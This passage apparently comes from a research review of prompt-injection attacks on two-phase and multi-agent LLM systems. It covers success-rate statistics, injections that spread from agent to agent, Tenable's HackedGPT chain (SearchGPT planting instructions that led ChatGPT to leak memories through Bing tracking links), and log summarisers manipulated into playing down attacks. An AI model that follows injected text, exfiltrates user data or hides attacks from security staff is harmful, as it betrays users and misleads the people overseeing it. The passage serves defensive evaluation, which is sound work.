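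Stages can also depend on each other. Hashmi and colleagues report that in the first phase of LLMail-Inject, 50.62% of emails got past the defence and 11.11% triggered the email tool. If the two were unrelated, about 5.6% would have done both, but Abdelnabi and colleagues count roughly 7,200 undetected tool calls, or 1.9% of emails. Emails that escaped detection were evidently less likely to trigger the tool, perhaps because the detectors recognised the wording that made the assistant call it.

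Multiplying the separate rates overstated the danger in that contest, but it could also understate it. Suppose 80 of 100 hints are blunt and 20 are subtle. The detector blocks every blunt hint and no subtle one, while the execution phase ignores every blunt hint and follows every subtle one. Tested separately, each stage lets 20% through, which suggests an overall rate of 4%, but the real rate is 20% because the same hints beat both stages. An adaptive attacker searches for hints that beat both stages, so it would select the subtle ones.

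### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

If each attempt has a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.047)^20 ≈ 62%

This assumes the attempts are independent and the chance stays the same each time. Under the same assumptions, the figure is 21% for five attempts and 91% for 50.

Whether it holds depends on what produces the 4.7% success rate. If every hostile bug report has a 4.7% chance of working on each run, submitting one report 20 times has about a 62% chance of succeeding at least once. If 4.7% of reports always work and the rest never do, submitting one randomly chosen report 20 times has only a 4.7% chance, though submitting 20 different reports would still have about a 62% chance. When Hu and colleagues ran each of the 11 successful reports five more times, none worked again, which counts against the second explanation.

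In Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, single attempts happened to succeed at the same 4.7% rate. If attempts were independent, the success rate would rise to 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so 100 attempts helped the attacker much less than independence would imply, probably because some targets were much harder than others.

An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than the formula predicts. A project's maintainers could stop the attempts early, for instance by blocking an account after its third strange report. But the attacker can send one report to each of 20 projects, so no maintainer sees more than one.

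### Injections that pass from model to model

Multi-agent systems provide more evidence about whether one model will act on an injection it receives from another. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, credit Lee and Tiwari (2024) with the first demonstration, in which malicious prompts copied themselves from agent to agent. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which sorts known attacks by the stages they complete, counts this attack as one of two early examples of an "AI worm".

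Paul and Nandy attacked a system of six agents that analyses company filings. They wrote 50 injections for each of 14 routes into the system. Injections succeeded 31% of the time through messages between agents, 43% through tool results and 19% through the user's input. These figures probably exaggerate the risk for any one model, because each is the highest rate among the three models tested, and all three date from 2024. However, the injections were fixed before the defences were added, so the figures could understate the risk from an attacker who adapts to those defences.

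Paul and Nandy's sanitiser checked the format and length of every message an agent sent or received, and looked for signs of an instruction. It reduced successful injections through tool results from 43% to 9.5%, but left the rate for messages between agents at 31%. They do not explain the difference. If the difference is real, developers cannot assume that a filter that works on web pages will also work on a handoff.

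Signing each message cryptographically reduced the rate between agents to 2.8%. That is surprising for the attacks in which a compromised agent writes the hostile message, since the agent could give it a valid signature. A signature proves who sent a handoff, but in a two-phase agent the attacker may have hijacked the model that sends it.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examines orchestrators that consult several subagents, one of which gives risky advice. The risk carried through in 26.4% of cases with the agent tool OpenCode, 29.4% with Pi and 34.1% with OpenClaw. The orchestrator could see a safer answer from another subagent in 65.6% of OpenCode tasks but only 20.0% of OpenClaw tasks, which may partly explain OpenClaw's higher rate. Across 16 systems, those that checked more often before acting tended to pass on less risk, but the correlation (−0.39) is weak enough that it could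 be due to chance. An execution phase that receives text from only one analysis phase has no competing answer to compare.

An injection keeps spreading only if each infected agent infects others. *Mind Viruses* (2026) measures the share of agents infected at each step of a chain, and estimates that an injection with infection probability *p* will spread exponentially if agents interact with more than 1/*p* others. In the paper's example, *p* is 16%, so agents would need to interact with more than six others. A two-phase agent has only one such step, from analysis to execution, so an attack can be dangerous there even if it can't spread further.

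### ChatGPT and its browsing model

The security company Tenable found this kind of failure in ChatGPT. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, explains that ChatGPT had another model, SearchGPT, read web pages for it. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories, the personal details that ChatGPT stores between conversations.

1. The attacker leaves an injection in a comment on a blog, and a user asks ChatGPT to summarise the blog.
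2. SearchGPT reads the comment, follows it, and ends its summary with instructions for ChatGPT.
3. The summary becomes part of the conversation. When the user sends another message, ChatGPT finds the instructions in what looks like its own earlier reply and follows them.
4. ChatGPT displays images whose web addresses carry the user's private information to the attacker.

Two other weaknesses helped the attack. A display fault hid the instructions from the user. OpenAI's link check should have blocked the addresses, but it allowed Bing links, including tracking links that forward visitors to other sites. Tenable prepared one such link for each letter of the alphabet and had ChatGPT spell out the private information with them. In another version, SearchGPT's output made ChatGPT save a new memory, so the leak continued in later conversations.

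Tenable's researchers demonstrated the attack on their own blogs and do not describe an attack on real users. They did most of the work on GPT-4o but confirmed that several attacks still worked on GPT-5. Tenable sent OpenAI the full report in December 2024, according to its advisory on the memory attack, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, which lists the flaw as unpatched. By November 2025, Tenable and OpenAI had worked together to fix some of the vulnerabilities.

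The demonstration gives no success rate, but it proves that every stage of the chain can succeed in a deployed system. It is also evidence against the idea that summarising makes an attack harmless. Unlike Cheng and Tsao's actor, which had access to the sender of each email, ChatGPT received free text where its own words would normally be.

### A test that could separate the five views

A better test would assume that the attacker already controls the analysis phase. Testers would replace that phase with an attacking model that can write anything the handoff format allows: any hint of up to 100 characters in Twin Agent, any permitted combination of values in a typed design, or any answer from the quarantined model in CaMeL. This sets the first two terms of the chain to 1, so all the testing effort goes into the stages where the designs differ.

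The attacker would know the sanitiser's prompt and rules, see what it blocks, and be able to revise an attack after watching a complete task. Hu and colleagues avoided searching over complete tasks because it requires so many runs: 100 rounds over their 232 bug reports would take 23,200. The testers could instead search on 20 reports, which would take 2,000 runs, and measure the best attacks on the other 212. People should also search for attacks, since they outperformed the automated method in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

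The same tasks should run on several current models, both strong and weak, with and without an attack. The runs without an attack show whether the agent still does useful work and how often it makes the harmful change by accident. Tasks need to give the execution phase a legitimate reason to use its dangerous tools, or a rate of zero will mean little. Foerster and colleagues point out a related problem with earlier evaluations, which focused on attacks that add an action to the plan. A fixed plan makes those attacks impossible, so testing them cannot reveal the weaknesses of a fixed plan.

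Testers should set separate goals for carried instructions and false findings, and count the results separately. For a carried instruction, the goal might be to create an unrelated file, while for a false finding it might be to get a working security check removed. Hidden tests would show whether the check still works. Testers should also submit the same false claim in an ordinary bug report to an analysis phase that nobody has hijacked, to find out how much the hijack adds.

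*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) shows that an injection's measured success rate can depend heavily on what counts as success. It tested models that summarise computer logs for security staff. One kind of injection never made the summary explicitly label an attack as harmless, but in 96% of cases the summary left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. When the system restricted the model's output, the rate of such summaries was still 38%, because the model could select a reassuring template.

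Proofs can replace some of this testing. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves a Dual LLM agent secure for every answer its quarantined model could give, which testing could not establish however many attacks were tried. But the proof covers only one plan, and the agent is secure there because the monitor always blocks replies based on private notes, even when there is no attack. A proof also covers only the property it states. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* proves that attackers cannot add steps to the plan of its multi-agent system, but branch steering remains possible.

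If an attack never succeeded in 300 tasks, its true success rate would probably be below 1%. Testing each design on a few hundred tasks could provide evidence for or against each view.

| View | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Separation leaves little to exploit | Carried instructions rarely work, even in unscreened prose | They often work once the attacker writes the handoff |
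| Short, screened text may cross | Success stays low as the search continues | A few short hints work reliably |
| Only typed values should cross | False findings do much less harm through typed values than through prose | They do about as much harm either way |
| The execution phase should read nothing untrusted | Policies stop most tampered values and the agent still completes most tasks | Tampered values get through, or most tasks fail |
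| Limits on actions matter most | Limits stop most of the harm that gets past other defences | Most of the harm comes from permitted actions |
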